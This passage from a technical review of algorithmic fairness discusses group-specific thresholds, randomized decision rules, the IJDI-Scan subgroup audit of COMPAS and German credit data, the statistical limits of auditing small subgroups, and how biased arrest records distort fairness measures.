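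They count it as an advantage that the lower curve limits the error rates achievable for both groups, because this gives the decision-maker a reason to improve predictions for the worse-served group. Until those predictions improve, however, the lottery discards useful information about the other group. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) raises a further objection, that two people in the same group with the same score may get different recommendations.

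Training a classifier on many features, perhaps under several constraints, requires a more general method. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2018) turns the problem into a series of ordinary classification problems in which each person in the training data has their own loss for D = 1 and for D = 0. After each round, the algorithm raises the penalty for the constraint that the classifier violates most, and trains again. The result is a rule that chooses at random among the trained classifiers. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the method to predictions with more than two classes.

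### COMPAS with two thresholds

Menghani and colleagues tried separate thresholds for Black defendants and everyone else on the COMPAS data.

| Threshold: Black, others | FPR: Black, others | FPR gap | TPR: Black, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.45 | 44.8%, 22.0% | 22.8 points | 72.0%, 49.3% |
| 0.50, 0.45 | 34.3%, 22.0% | 12.3 points | 62.8%, 49.3% |
| 0.45, 0.40 | 44.8%, 32.5% | 12.3 points | 72.0%, 61.0% |
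| 0.50, 0.40 | 34.3%, 32.5% | 1.8 points | 62.8%, 61.0% |

The last row nearly satisfies equalized odds without a lottery, so the two groups' ROC curves almost coincide in this region. If c_FN stays fixed and 0.45 was the best threshold for everyone, the new thresholds correspond to giving a false positive 22% more weight than before for a Black defendant and 19% less for anyone else.

The two middle rows have the same FPR gap but different effects. Raising the threshold for Black defendants spares about a tenth of the harmless ones a high-risk label but makes the tool miss more reoffenders. Lowering it for other defendants removes no high-risk labels and adds them for about a tenth of the harmless people in that group. The last row combines the two changes, so half of its reduction in the gap comes from extra false positives.

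### Drawing thresholds at random

A different remedy leaves group membership out. Menghani and colleagues consider drawing a new threshold for each person, with equal probability anywhere from θ − Δ to θ + Δ. The chance of receiving D = 1 then rises steadily from 0 to 1 across the band:

chance of D = 1 at risk p = (p − θ + Δ)/(2Δ).

In the proof, everyone in one group has risk p_A, everyone in the other has a lower risk p_B, and the classifier estimates both risks correctly. The FPR gap is the chance that a threshold falls between p_B and p_A, which is at most (p_A − p_B)/(2Δ). The tool therefore satisfies the linear limit for any λ of at least 1/(2Δ). For example, with thresholds between 25% and 75%, Δ is 0.25, and groups at 51% and 49% risk have FPRs of 52% and 48% instead of 100% and 0%. The gap is 4 points for a risk difference of 2 points, so λ = 2 is enough.

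The guarantee can fail when risks vary within groups. In the earlier two-county example, every defendant's risk is either 60% or at most 35%. A band from 40% to 60% changes nobody's label, so the court still breaches the limit at every λ. The guarantee holds for any mix of risks if the band covers all of them. Everyone's chance of D = 1 is then a linear function of their risk, and the FPR gap is exactly 1/(2Δ) times the difference in average risk.

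Randomizing sacrifices little expected utility when it affects people near the break-even risk, because either recommendation has almost the same expected utility for them. If both error costs are 1 and the band is centred on 50%, nobody's expected loss exceeds Δ/4, or about 0.06 when Δ is 0.25. The moral objection to randomizing is more serious. Menghani and colleagues say that random thresholds increase the variation between individual outcomes, so introducing them deliberately is undesirable. They add that defendants already face something similar when courts assign them at random to harsher or more lenient judges, but this is a weak defence because many people regard the luck of the judge as a fault in the system. A sharp threshold has a similar fault, though, because it gives people at 49.9% and 50.1% opposite labels based on a difference that no risk estimate can reliably detect.

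### When the best rule selects from the bottom

All the thresholds so far give D = 1 to people above them. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Mieke Wilms and Christoph Heitz prove that the best rule sometimes gives D = 1 to people below the threshold instead. They look for the Pareto frontier, the set of rules that can't be improved on either the decision-maker's utility or fairness without doing worse on the other. Their fairness score follows the framework of Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, so it can reward, for example, equal utility across groups or higher utility for the worst-off group.

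They prove that every rule on the frontier uses one threshold per group, and that each group's rule selects either everyone above its threshold or everyone below it. The proof changes the chance of D = 1 for people at two different levels of risk while keeping their group's average utility fixed. If the group's rule isn't a threshold of either kind, some change like this raises the decision-maker's utility.

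Selecting from below can be optimal for whole-group utility only when D = 1 helps some people on average and harms others. Their numerical example could describe a hospital choosing patients for a drug, where Y = 1 means the drug would work. Treating such a patient has a utility of 1 for both the hospital and the patient. Treating anyone else has a utility of −0.5 for the hospital and −1 for the patient. The hospital's best threshold is a 33% chance of success, but treatment benefits a patient on average only above 50%. The two groups are equally large, and the average chance of success is 45% in group 0 and 62.5% in group 1.

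As the permitted gap in average utility shrinks, the best rule raises group 0's threshold, which spares some patients a drug that would probably harm them. It also lowers group 1's threshold, which harms group 1. At a gap of 0.18, group 0's threshold is 42% and the hospital treats everyone in group 1. To narrow the gap further, the hospital starts to withhold the drug from the members of group 1 with the best chance of success, because it loses least by refusing them for each unit it takes off the group's total utility. When it refuses a patient with a 90% chance, the hospital loses 0.85 and the group's total falls by 0.8, so the hospital loses about 1.06 per unit. When it refuses a patient with a 60% chance, it loses 0.4 and the total falls by 0.2, so it loses 2 per unit.

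Few doctors would be willing to apply such a rule. As with the earlier cancer drug, the demand for equality causes the problem, since refusing these patients doesn't help group 0. Limiting only the FPR or only the TPR never produces this result, because D = 1 then counts the same for everyone in the comparison. The theorem allows only one fairness score at a time, so it doesn't cover equalized odds.

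Predictive parity can also lead to selection from below, as Baumann, Hannák and Heitz proved in 2022. Suppose a bank must have the same share of repaid loans, v, in both groups. Since v fixes the average value of a loan, the bank wants to make as many loans as possible if that value is positive. If v is above a group's base rate, the bank starts with the applicants most likely to repay and keeps lending until the average chance of repayment falls to v. If v is below the base rate, even lending to everyone would give too high an average, so the bank must reject some of its best applicants.

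If v is 56% and a group has 50 applicants with a 90% chance of repaying and 50 with a 50% chance, the bank lends to all 50 of the weaker applicants and about nine of the stronger ones. In the paper's simulation, a repaid loan earns the bank 7, a default loses 3, and the group with the higher base rate is a tenth the size of the other. The best common value of v is 56%, which is below the small group's base rate. The bank therefore turns away that group's most reliable applicants so that it can keep lending to riskier people in the large group. Requiring sufficiency, which also equalizes the false omission rate, causes some unfairness of this kind within every group but one.

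### Effects on later credit scores

A constraint that increases lending to a disadvantaged group may harm that group, because borrowers who default end up with worse credit. Liu and colleagues model this by adding up the expected change in credit score for everyone who receives a loan, with no change for those the bank refuses. They assume that the bank refuses some applicants whose scores a loan would be expected to raise, since a default costs the bank far more than a repaid loan earns. Under this assumption, a bank that only maximizes profit never lowers a group's average score.

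Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100, so a loan raises the expected score of anyone with more than a 67% chance of repaying. As in the earlier loan example, the bank needs an 83% chance of repayment. A small group has 100 applicants, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 50% chance.

| Share of the group that receives loans | Average change in credit score |
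|---|---|
| 20% (the bank's own choice) | +7.0 |
| 50% | +8.5 |
| 80% | +1.0 |
| 90% | −1.5 |

Now suppose the other group has 10,000 applicants and the bank profitably lends to 90% of them. Under statistical parity, raising the small group's share to 90% costs the bank 104 units of profit, while cutting the large group's share to 20% would cost 2,800. The bank therefore lends too much to the small group, and that group's average score falls. Liu and colleagues prove that this can also happen under equal opportunity, and that neither criterion is always safer.

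Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. If 30 of its 100 members have a 95% chance of repaying and the rest have a 5% chance, the bank lends to the 30 and reaches a TPR of 89%. In a much larger group, half the applicants have a 90% chance and half have a 60% chance, so the bank lends only to the more reliable half and its TPR is 60%. The cheapest way for the bank to equalize the TPRs is to refuse about ten of the 30 reliable applicants in the small group.

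Constraints do better when the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay, because it then lends too little without them. Liu and colleagues suggest the more direct approach of maximizing the group's average score subject to a limit on lost profit. In the table, the bank would lend to 50% of the group and give up 24 units of profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) similarly trains classifiers with a constraint on the later outcome. The later outcome is a better target than an error rate if one can predict the effects of a loan. But the model covers a single round of lending, and a bank that misjudged how a default affects a borrower would make the wrong number of loans.

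### Group thresholds under US law

Setting a different threshold for each race means treating people differently because of their race, known in American law as disparate treatment. Liu and colleagues note that such thresholds may face legal challenges. Disparate-impact law, by contrast, has given institutions a reason to look for less discriminatory alternatives, policies that serve the same legitimate aim with a smaller disparity.

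Wilms and Heitz suggest using the Pareto frontier to check whether such an alternative exists. Its position depends only on how risks are distributed in each group, so an auditor doesn't need to build a competing classifier. But the frontier includes rules that explicitly use group membership, so a bank whose system falls short of it may have no lawful way to do better.

Executive Order 14281, of April 23, 2025, directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center. An executive order can't repeal a statute, but agencies can change how they interpret one. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't provide for disparate-impact liability. The rule took effect on July 21, and Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes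 to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement. The National Consumer Law Center objects that the rule contradicts 50 years of authority from Congress, courts and regulators. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau.

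The accounting firm KPMG points out that the rule still prohibits disparate treatment. In consumer credit, the bureau has therefore stopped pressing lenders to reduce disparities, while the most direct way to reduce them remains legally risky.

Leaving group membership out of the data may not remove that risk. Wilms and Heitz examined an algorithm that predicts income from census records without access to the protected attribute. When it had to keep the groups' selection rates within five percentage points of each other, its recommendations came close to those that a lower threshold for one group and a higher one for the other would produce, because other features partly revealed group membership. This is a single example, but the multiplier derivation suggests that any method that searches for the highest utility under such a constraint can gain utility by approximating group thresholds.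 Courts would then have to decide whether a classifier that does so indirectly is treating people differently because of their group.

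## Testing a classifier for subgroups that breach the limit

A classifier can meet a limit for every race and for both sexes and still breach it by a wide margin for some combination of race and sex. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, in which a classifier labels only the Black men and the white women. It labels half of each race and half of each sex, but 100% of two combined groups and 0% of the other two. Separate thresholds for each race would not reveal or repair this, so an auditor has to check combinations.

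Menghani and colleagues define a subgroup by choosing one or more values of each attribute, such as women under 25, of any race, charged with a felony. An attribute with v values allows 2^v − 1 choices. Their COMPAS data record sex, race (six values), whether the defendant is under 25, prior offences (three bands) and whether the charge is a felony, so there are 3 × 63 × 3 × 7 × 3 = 11,907 possible subgroups. Their German credit data cover 1,000 people, but the nine attributes allow about 24 billion subgroups. With so many subgroups, some will exceed almost any limit by chance.

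### How IJDI-Scan works

Menghani and colleagues call their method IJDI-Scan, after the initials of "insufficiently justified disparate impact". It adapts Bias Scan, which Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, designed to find subgroups whose risk a model over- or underestimates. For false positives, the steps are these:

1. Keep only the people with Y = 0. (For true positives, keep those with Y = 1.)
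2. Give each person a permitted probability of receiving D = 1:

r_i = average FPR + λ × (p_i − p̄).

The average of this quantity over a subgroup is the highest FPR that the linear limit allows for that subgroup. In the court example at λ = 1, the quantity is 64% for a defendant at 70% risk and 14% for one at 20% risk. Group A may therefore have at most 15.8 false positives, but it has 18, so it breaches the limit.

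3. Score each subgroup by comparing two explanations of its labels. Under the first, the permitted probabilities are correct. Under the second, the odds of D = 1 are q times higher for everyone in the subgroup, where q is above 1 and fits the data best. The score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

F(S) = max over q of [(false positives in S) × log q − Σ log(1 − r_i + q × r_i)].

Group A scores 0.9 at λ = 0, 0.3 at λ = 1 and zero at λ = 2, where its FPR is exactly at the limit.

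4. Start from a random subgroup and improve one attribute at a time. With the other attributes fixed, find the set of values that gives the highest score, then move to the next attribute, until the score stops rising. Zhang and Neill's scoring function lets the program sort an attribute's values so that it needs to check only a few sets, not all 63 for race. The search can get stuck at a subgroup that no single change improves, so the program repeats it from several starting points.
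5. Correct two edge cases and search again. If the subgroup found has a lower average risk than everyone else, the program applies the exception for lower-risk subgroups by raising the members' risks until the averages match. A permitted probability can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. At λ = 3, for example, a defendant at 70% risk gets 136%. The program cuts such values to 0 or 1, and if that lowers the subgroup's permitted average, it raises other members' probabilities to compensate.
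6. Test for significance by simulation. Redraw everyone's recommendation at random from the permitted probabilities, run the whole search on the simulated data and record the highest score. After many repetitions, a real subgroup is significant at the 5% level if its score exceeds 95% of these maximum scores.

Kearns and colleagues objected that searching all possible subgroups, as Zhang and Neill did, creates a severe multiple-testing problem and risks overfitting. The simulations account for the multiple testing, because the program searches the simulated data as thoroughly as the real data. But the search can still exaggerate the gaps it finds, since it favors subgroups in which chance has widened the gap. When Zhang and Neill held back half of their data, the biases they had detected had the same direction in that half but were smaller. An auditor should therefore measure the size of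 a gap on people who were not included in the search.

### Tests with known answers

In their first experiment, Menghani and colleagues kept the attributes of the COMPAS defendants but invented their risks. Risks were spread evenly over 51% ± k points in one chosen subgroup and 49% ± k points elsewhere, and a threshold of 50% turned them into labels. For k of 1 or more, the smallest λ that permits the resulting FPR gap is

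λ* = (75/k) × (4,999 − k²)/(7,497 − k²).

| k | Risks in the subgroup | Risks elsewhere | Cut-off λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% to 52% | 48% to 50% | 50 |
| 3 | 48% to 54% | 46% to 52% | 16.7 |
| 10 | 41% to 61% | 39% to 59% | 5.0 |

As shown earlier, the cut-off falls as the risks spread out. Over 100 runs for each setting, the scan's result largely matched the chosen subgroup when λ was below the cut-off and had almost no overlap with it when λ was above. The search therefore works when the auditor knows everyone's true risk. The experiment can't show whether the limit is good, because the cut-off comes from the same inequality that the scan tests.

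The second experiment used more realistic risks, from a logistic regression on the COMPAS data. Menghani and colleagues randomly picked a subgroup defined by age, sex and race, and raised the classifier's predictions for its members without changing their true risks. A small bias raised a prediction of 40% to 47%, and a larger one raised it to 64%. In other runs, they lowered the subgroup's threshold by an equivalent amount.

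The test found the small biases best at intermediate values of λ. At λ = 0, subgroups with high true risks have large FPR gaps and score higher than the subgroup with the injected bias. A moderate λ permits most of those gaps but doesn't permit a larger one for the biased subgroup, because its true risks haven't risen. At a large λ, even slight differences in risk permit almost any gap, so the test misses the biased subgroup too.

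Menghani and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms both error-rate balance and risk-adjusted regression. The claim about regression is doubtful because they used a large λ to stand in for it, and the actual regression should readily detect a lower threshold for one subgroup. A λ that detects well is also not necessarily the right weight to put on a gap, since the best λ for detection depends on how widely risks differ in the data.

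The scan performed almost as well when it had to estimate the risks from the simulated outcomes. This was an easy test, though, because one logistic regression had generated the risks and another estimated them. Menghani and colleagues acknowledge that a model of the wrong form, or too little data, could bias the results.

### What the scan found in COMPAS

The COMPAS audit covers 7,214 defendants and uses ProPublica's cut-off for a high-risk label. After finding a subgroup, Menghani and colleagues adjusted its threshold to remove the breach and searched again. These are the first three subgroups with excessive FPRs at each λ, with their scores:

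| λ | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | More than 5 prior offences, any race except "other" (135.7) | Under 25, any race except "other" (83.3) | Black or Native American, 25 or over, at least 1 prior offence (47.9) |
| 0.3 | More than 5 prior offences, any race except white and "other" (74.5) | Under 25, any race except Asian and Native American (47.6) | Black or Native American, 25 or over, 1 to 5 prior offences (27.1) |
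| 1 | Black, Hispanic or Native American, more than 5 prior offences, felony charge (9.2) | Black, Hispanic or white women under 25, no prior offences or more than 5, felony charge (7.5) | Black, at most 5 prior offences (10.4) |
| 3 or 10 | None | None | None |

At λ = 0 the scan mostly finds people with high risks, such as those with long records. Young women charged with felonies appear only at λ = 1. Their FPR is less elevated than that of some other subgroups, but their risk is barely above average, so the allowance permits less of the gap. The scan for true positives also finds young women at λ = 1, specifically white women under 25, and finds nothing at λ = 3 or above. At λ = 1 the third score in the table is higher than the second. This can happen because correcting one subgroup lowers the FPR among people outside another subgroup, which widens that other subgroup's gap.

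The definition of the young women's subgroup is suspicious. It includes women with no prior offences and women with more than five, but not those in between, and there is no obvious reason for COMPAS to treat the two extremes alike. The search may have fitted noise. Penalising complicated definitions makes this less likely. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) describes a related scan that subtracts such a penalty from each subgroup's score. When Zhang and Neill added a penalty to their own COMPAS audit, one subgroup's definition shrank from four attributes to two, while its score fell only from 28.6 to 24.5.

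That earlier audit gives some independent support for a bias against women. After allowing for prior offences, it found a group of 202 women charged with misdemeanors whose predicted reoffending rate was 38%, compared with an actual rate of 21%. But the women in the later audit faced felony charges, so the two subgroups match on sex but not on the rest of the description.

Whether the other findings reveal unfairness depends on which attributes belong in the search. Kearns and colleagues define subgroups only by protected attributes. Menghani and colleagues also include prior offences, but discrimination law does not usually protect people with more than five prior offences as a group. A long record may be a good reason for a high-risk label. An auditor concerned with race, sex and age could leave prior offences out of the search and still use them to estimate risk.

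### Why breaches persist in German credit

In the German credit data, where D = 1 is the unfavorable label, the scan still found breaches at λ = 10. The first subgroup scored only 2.7, but after the correction, the next subgroup, women in free housing with little or moderate money in their checking accounts, scored 14.5. For true positives, the top score rose from 37.9 at λ = 0 to 42.5 at λ = 10, although a looser limit should make breaches less serious.

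Menghani and colleagues suggest that credit agencies may use sharp cut-offs on savings, loan length and similar characteristics. However, the recommendations they audited came from a logistic regression they trained on the data, not from an agency. They also trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to estimate the risks. A breach therefore partly measures how far the two models disagree.

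Two features of the method could make that disagreement look like a severe breach. First, if the forest estimated risks for the same applicants it had learned from, it would have partly memorized their outcomes and given almost all the creditworthy ones similarly low risks. Differences in average risk would then be too small to justify much of a gap at any λ. Second, at λ = 10, a ten-point difference in risk changes the permitted probability by 100 points, so the program clips many values to 0 or 1. Even one D = 1 for someone with a permitted probability near zero then counts as strong evidence of a breach. Menghani and colleagues attribute scores that rise with λ in their simulated tests to this clipping. The German results are weak evidence about lending, and the audit would be worth repeating with risks estimated on separate data.

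### Small subgroups

Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, compare two firms that each hire 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants. The first has 100 applicants of each sex. The second has only 10 of each, so hiring one more woman and one fewer man would have made the disparity favor women. The small numbers in the court example create similar uncertainty. With 50 and 60 non-reoffenders in the two groups, a 95% confidence interval for the 16-point FPR gap runs from about −1 to 33 points, but with ten times as many people and the same rates, it runs from 11 to 21.

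*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates when a subgroup is too small to show a significant difference. If half the population receives an unfavorable decision, at least 9 members of a subgroup of 10 must receive one for the difference to be significant. If 90% of the population receives one, a subgroup must have at least 35 members even if all of them receive it, because 35 people would all receive it by chance 2.5% of the time. These figures apply to a single subgroup chosen in advance. The simplest correction for multiple tests divides the 2.5% by the number of subgroups, which is 11,907 in the COMPAS data, and raises the minimum from 35 to 125. IJDI-Scan's simulations account for the overlap between subgroups, so they require less evidence than this correction but still more than a single test.

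More data would help, but *Access Denied* (2025) reports that auditors often struggle to get data with enough people in each subgroup. It also reports that people in small combined groups may have the greatest need for privacy.

Finding no breach in a small subgroup is therefore not evidence that the subgroup is treated fairly. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish an optimist, who presumes a model fair until the data show otherwise, from a pessimist, who presumes it unfair. Suppose no group's FPR may exceed 40%. By their method, group A's 18 false positives among 50 people are consistent with a true rate from 25% to 47%, so the optimist passes the tool and the pessimist fails it. IJDI-Scan uses the optimist's presumption. That is reasonable for deciding which subgroups to investigate first, but a court that wants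 to certify its tool as safe for everyone should have to meet the pessimist's standard.

To handle small subgroups, Kearns and colleagues multiply each gap by the subgroup's share of the population before comparing the result with a limit. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for minorities. With a limit of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, and a developer can pass the audit by collecting less data about a group the model serves badly. IJDI-Scan avoids part of this problem because its evidence depends on the number of subgroup members in the data, not their share of it, but a developer who collects little data can still escape detection.

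### Significant gaps and large gaps

IJDI-Scan's score depends on both the size of a gap and the number of people in the subgroup. At λ = 0 and an average FPR of 27%, a subgroup of 500 with an FPR of 36% scores 9.1, while a subgroup of 10 with an FPR of 80% scores 6.0. The scan would report the larger subgroup first, although each harmless person in the smaller one is far more likely to get a high-risk label. The tables for COMPAS and German credit give scores but no subgroup sizes or error rates, so a reader can't tell whether a high score means a wide gap or a large subgroup. Raghavan and Kim note that some American courts require a disparity to be large enough to matter in practice as well as statistically significant.

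*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) combines the two in one number, the "significant excess", which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. For the court, it is zero with 110 non-reoffenders and 11 points with 1,100. The paper also proposes a training method that mostly ignores gaps that lack good evidence, so that a model doesn't lose accuracy by correcting noise. An auditor could apply the same idea to the part of a gap that exceeds λ times the risk difference. At λ = 1, half of the court's gap is within the allowance, and the significant excess with 1,100 non-reoffenders would be about 5 points if the risks were known exactly. A policymaker would find this easier to interpret than a likelihood ratio, but a real gap in a small subgroup could still count as zero.

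If the scans for false and true positives each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, running both can raise the overall chance to nearly 10%. Separate scans may also miss a subgroup slightly above both limits, because neither excess is significant on its own. Menghani and colleagues suggest a combined scan as future work. It would have to add the evidence about both gaps without letting a low rate of one kind offset a high rate of the other.

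### When two disadvantages add up

Finding that a classifier breaches the limit for young women doesn't show that being young and being female interact. COMPAS might overpredict for young people and for women separately, and the two effects might just add. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) tests a common rule for auditing language models, which flags a combination of two identities if the model treats it worse than either identity alone. On 150 artificial datasets without any interactions, each with 738 combinations, the rule wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 combinations per dataset. A method that first predicts the sum of the separate effects flagged an average of 0.09.

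IJDI-Scan has no such additive baseline. This doesn't matter for the limit itself, because a harmless young woman with a high-risk label is no better off if separate biases by age and sex produced it. It does matter for the remedy, because correcting the predictions by age and by sex would be enough if the effects only add, whereas an interaction needs a correction specific to young women.

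## What the derivations assume about costs, outcomes and use

Every limit derived so far depends on the costs of errors, each person's risk and each person's outcome, and someone has to supply these numbers. The derivations assume that errors have the same costs in every group, that the recorded outcomes are correct and complete, and that a recommendation affects everyone in the same way. The linear limit also treats a difference in risk, whatever its cause, as a reason for a difference in error rates.

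### When errors cost one group more

In the derivation by Menghani and colleagues, c_FP cancels because it is the same for everybody. If it differs between groups, it stays in the limit. For two groups that make up the whole population, the same steps give

c_Δ × (FPR(A) − FPR(B)) ≤ gain(A) − gain(B).

Here gain(A) is p(A) × (c_FP + c_FN) − c_FP, calculated with group A's own costs, and p(A) is the average risk of its members with Y = 0. In the court example, p(A) is 0.38 and p(B) is 0.30. With c_Δ and both of group B's costs at 1, the permitted gap is as follows:

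| Group A's c_FP | Group A's c_FN | Permitted FPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16 points |
| 1.2 | 1 | 3.6 points |
| 1 | 1.2 | 23.6 points |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 11.2 points |

Suppose a needless detention costs 1.2 rather than 1 in group A, because more of its members would lose their jobs. The permitted gap falls from 16 points to 3.6, and it disappears once that cost passes about 1.26. The two error costs now matter separately, whereas before only their sum did. People who are unsure of one cost ratio would have to give one for each group, and small mistakes would change the permitted gap a lot. Different costs also justify different thresholds even without any concern for parity, since the break-even risk is 1.2/2.2, or 55%, in group A and 50% in group B.

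More strangely, the derivations from equal group utility can require a lower TPR for the group that gains more from each loan. Suppose a loan is worth 4 to people in group A who repay it and 3 to people in group B who repay it, and a refusal is worth 0. Equal average utility among people who would repay requires 4 × TPR(A) = 3 × TPR(B). If group B's TPR is 80%, group A's must be 60%.

A regulator usually doesn't know what a loan is worth to each applicant. Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2021), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, show that a wrong guess can make a parity constraint harm the very group it is meant to help. In their example, a repaid loan earns the bank 1 and a default loses 2, so the bank lends to anyone with more than a 67% chance of repaying. With 84 applicants in each group, the example looks like this:

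| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of repaying | 75% for 56 people, 25% for 28 | 100% for 28 people, 0% for 56 |
| Loans without a constraint | 56 | 28 |
| TPR without a constraint | 42/49 = 86% | 28/28 = 100% |
| Loans under equal opportunity | 56 | 24 |

Everyone values a loan equally, so group B is worse off. But the regulator assumes that a loan benefits only people who repay it, and therefore requires equal TPRs. The bank could comply by lending to group A's other 28 applicants, which would lose it 35, or by refusing four reliable borrowers in group B, which would lose it only 4.

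Ben-Porat and colleagues also prove that equalizing the assumed utilities doesn't harm the group that was worse off before the constraint, provided the assumed and true utilities agree on which group that is. The bank's most profitable common level of assumed utility lies between the two groups' original levels, so everyone in the worse-off group who had a loan keeps it. A regulator can therefore make large errors about the size of the utilities, as long as it identifies the right group. If each of its estimates is within a factor of 1.2 of the truth, it can be confident which group is worse off when one group's estimated average is more than 1.44 times the other's.

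The proof assumes that no type of applicant loses from a loan on average. The paper says its results hold without this assumption, but the result proved here does not. The constraint may lead lenders to give credit to people who will probably default, and if default harms them enough, the worse-off group ends up even worse off, as in the model of Liu and colleagues.

### Re-arrest and reoffending

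The linear limit uses recorded outcomes twice, to identify people with Y = 0 and to estimate everyone's risk. In the COMPAS data, the recorded outcome is a new arrest. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, object that many offences never lead to an arrest and that the chance of arrest varies with race, partly because police patrol some neighborhoods more heavily. They make a similar objection to "failure to appear", which courts often treat as flight. In surveys, people who missed court gave reasons such as work, scheduling and transport, and these difficulties also vary with race and class.

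The evidence of biased arrests is strongest for drugs. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, cite survey data in which Black people are an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of those arrested for drug offences. For violent crime the evidence is mixed. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) notes that the racial make-up of violent offenders is roughly the same in victims' reports as in arrest data, but Bao and colleagues point out that the chance of arrest for a violent crime still varies with race.

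Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also estimate a gap of 12% to 19% between Black defendants and otherwise similar people in the COMPAS data, and suggest that biased arrests are the likely cause. They describe this as a gap in risk scores in one place and a gap in recidivism rates in another. Only a gap in recidivism rates would be relevant to the outcomes, and differences that the data don't record could explain part of it.

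An example shows how biased arrests affect the limit. Suppose two groups of 100 people behave identically. In each, 50 people have a 60% risk of reoffending and 50 have a 20% risk. The police arrest 90% of reoffenders in group A, 50% in group B, and nobody who has not reoffended. The risks of re-arrest are then 54% and 18% in group A, and 30% and 10% in group B. A tool that accurately predicts the risk of re-arrest and uses a 50% threshold labels 50 people in group A high risk and nobody in group B.

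| | Judged by re-arrests | Judged by actual offences |
|---|---|---|
| FPR: A, B | 35.9%, 0% | 33.3%, 0% |
| Average risk of people with Y = 0: A, B | 30.9%, 18.8% | 33.3%, 33.3% |
| Permitted gap at λ = 3 | 36.6 points | 0 points |

The tool passes at λ = 3 if it is judged by re-arrests, but fails at every λ if it is judged by offences, because the groups have the same risk of offending. Biased arrests created both the disparity in labels and the difference in measured risk that appears to justify that disparity.

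Menghani and colleagues acknowledge the criticism of COMPAS data and reply that they audit the tool's scores instead of accepting them as the truth. But their audit still uses re-arrest as the outcome. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, ProPublica's two-year files keep too many reoffenders because ProPublica applied its two-year cut-off date only to people who did not reoffend. If the audit uses these files as published, the mistake raises the estimated risks on the right-hand side of the limit.

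A more detailed risk model won't solve the problem of biased arrests. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, discuss two people with similar arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. Adding neighborhood to the model correctly raises that person's predicted chance of re-arrest. But the same record in a heavily policed area suggests less offending than it would elsewhere, so adding neighborhood makes the model worse at predicting offenses.

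Better estimates need information from outside the arrest records. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023), a study of Harris County, Texas, uses national surveys to estimate how often each type of crime leads to an arrest in each group. Dividing arrests by that rate gives an estimate of offences. In the example, dividing 54% by 0.9 and 30% by 0.5 gives the true risk of 60% in both groups. The correction depends on the accuracy of the surveys, and national arrest rates may not fit one county.

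*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell, 2020) instead calculates how a tool's fairness would change under different amounts of bias. In the example, an auditor might know that police arrest 90% of reoffenders in group A but not know the rate in group B. At λ = 3, the tool passes only if group B's rate is above about 83%, so a gap of about seven points between the groups' arrest rates is enough to make the tool fail.

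### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Calculating an FPR requires the outcomes of people who received D = 1. If the court detains all of them, nobody can find out what they would have done if released. A bank has the same problem with applicants it refuses. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Treating an absence of arrests as good behavior can change whether a court appears to meet the limit. Suppose the court in the running example detains everyone with a high-risk label for the full two years. None of them is free to reoffend, so the records show Y = 0 for all 60 in group A and all 40 in group B. The recorded FPRs are 60/92 = 65% in group A and 40/88 = 45% in group B. A model trained on these records would assign zero risk to people with high-risk labels, so the average risk of people with Y = 0 would be about 7% in group A and 11% in group B. Group A now has the lower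 measured risk and the higher FPR, so the court breaches the limit at every λ, whereas it met the limit at λ = 2 with the true outcomes. Most pretrial detention is shorter than two years, so real records are less distorted.

One remedy is to assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same recorded risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in court, explain that this can fail because a judge may have detained someone based on information missing from the data, such as a gang tattoo. They describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and other researchers that used the random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release many people whom strict judges would detain, and those people's outcomes help fill the gap. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges detain, the researchers had to try different assumptions.

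Decisions can also change outcomes. Blandin and Kash (2023), in *Generalizing Group Fairness in Machine Learning via Utilities*, give an invented example with 500 prisoners in each group. Here D = 1 means release and Y = 1 means not reoffending, so both values are favorable.

| Type of person | Reoffends if released | Reoffends if detained | Minority: released, detained | Majority: released, detained |
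|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | 160, 40 | 160, 40 |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 20, 40 | 20, 20 |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 10, 80 | 80, 80 |
| Dangerous | Yes | Yes | 30, 120 | 20, 80 |

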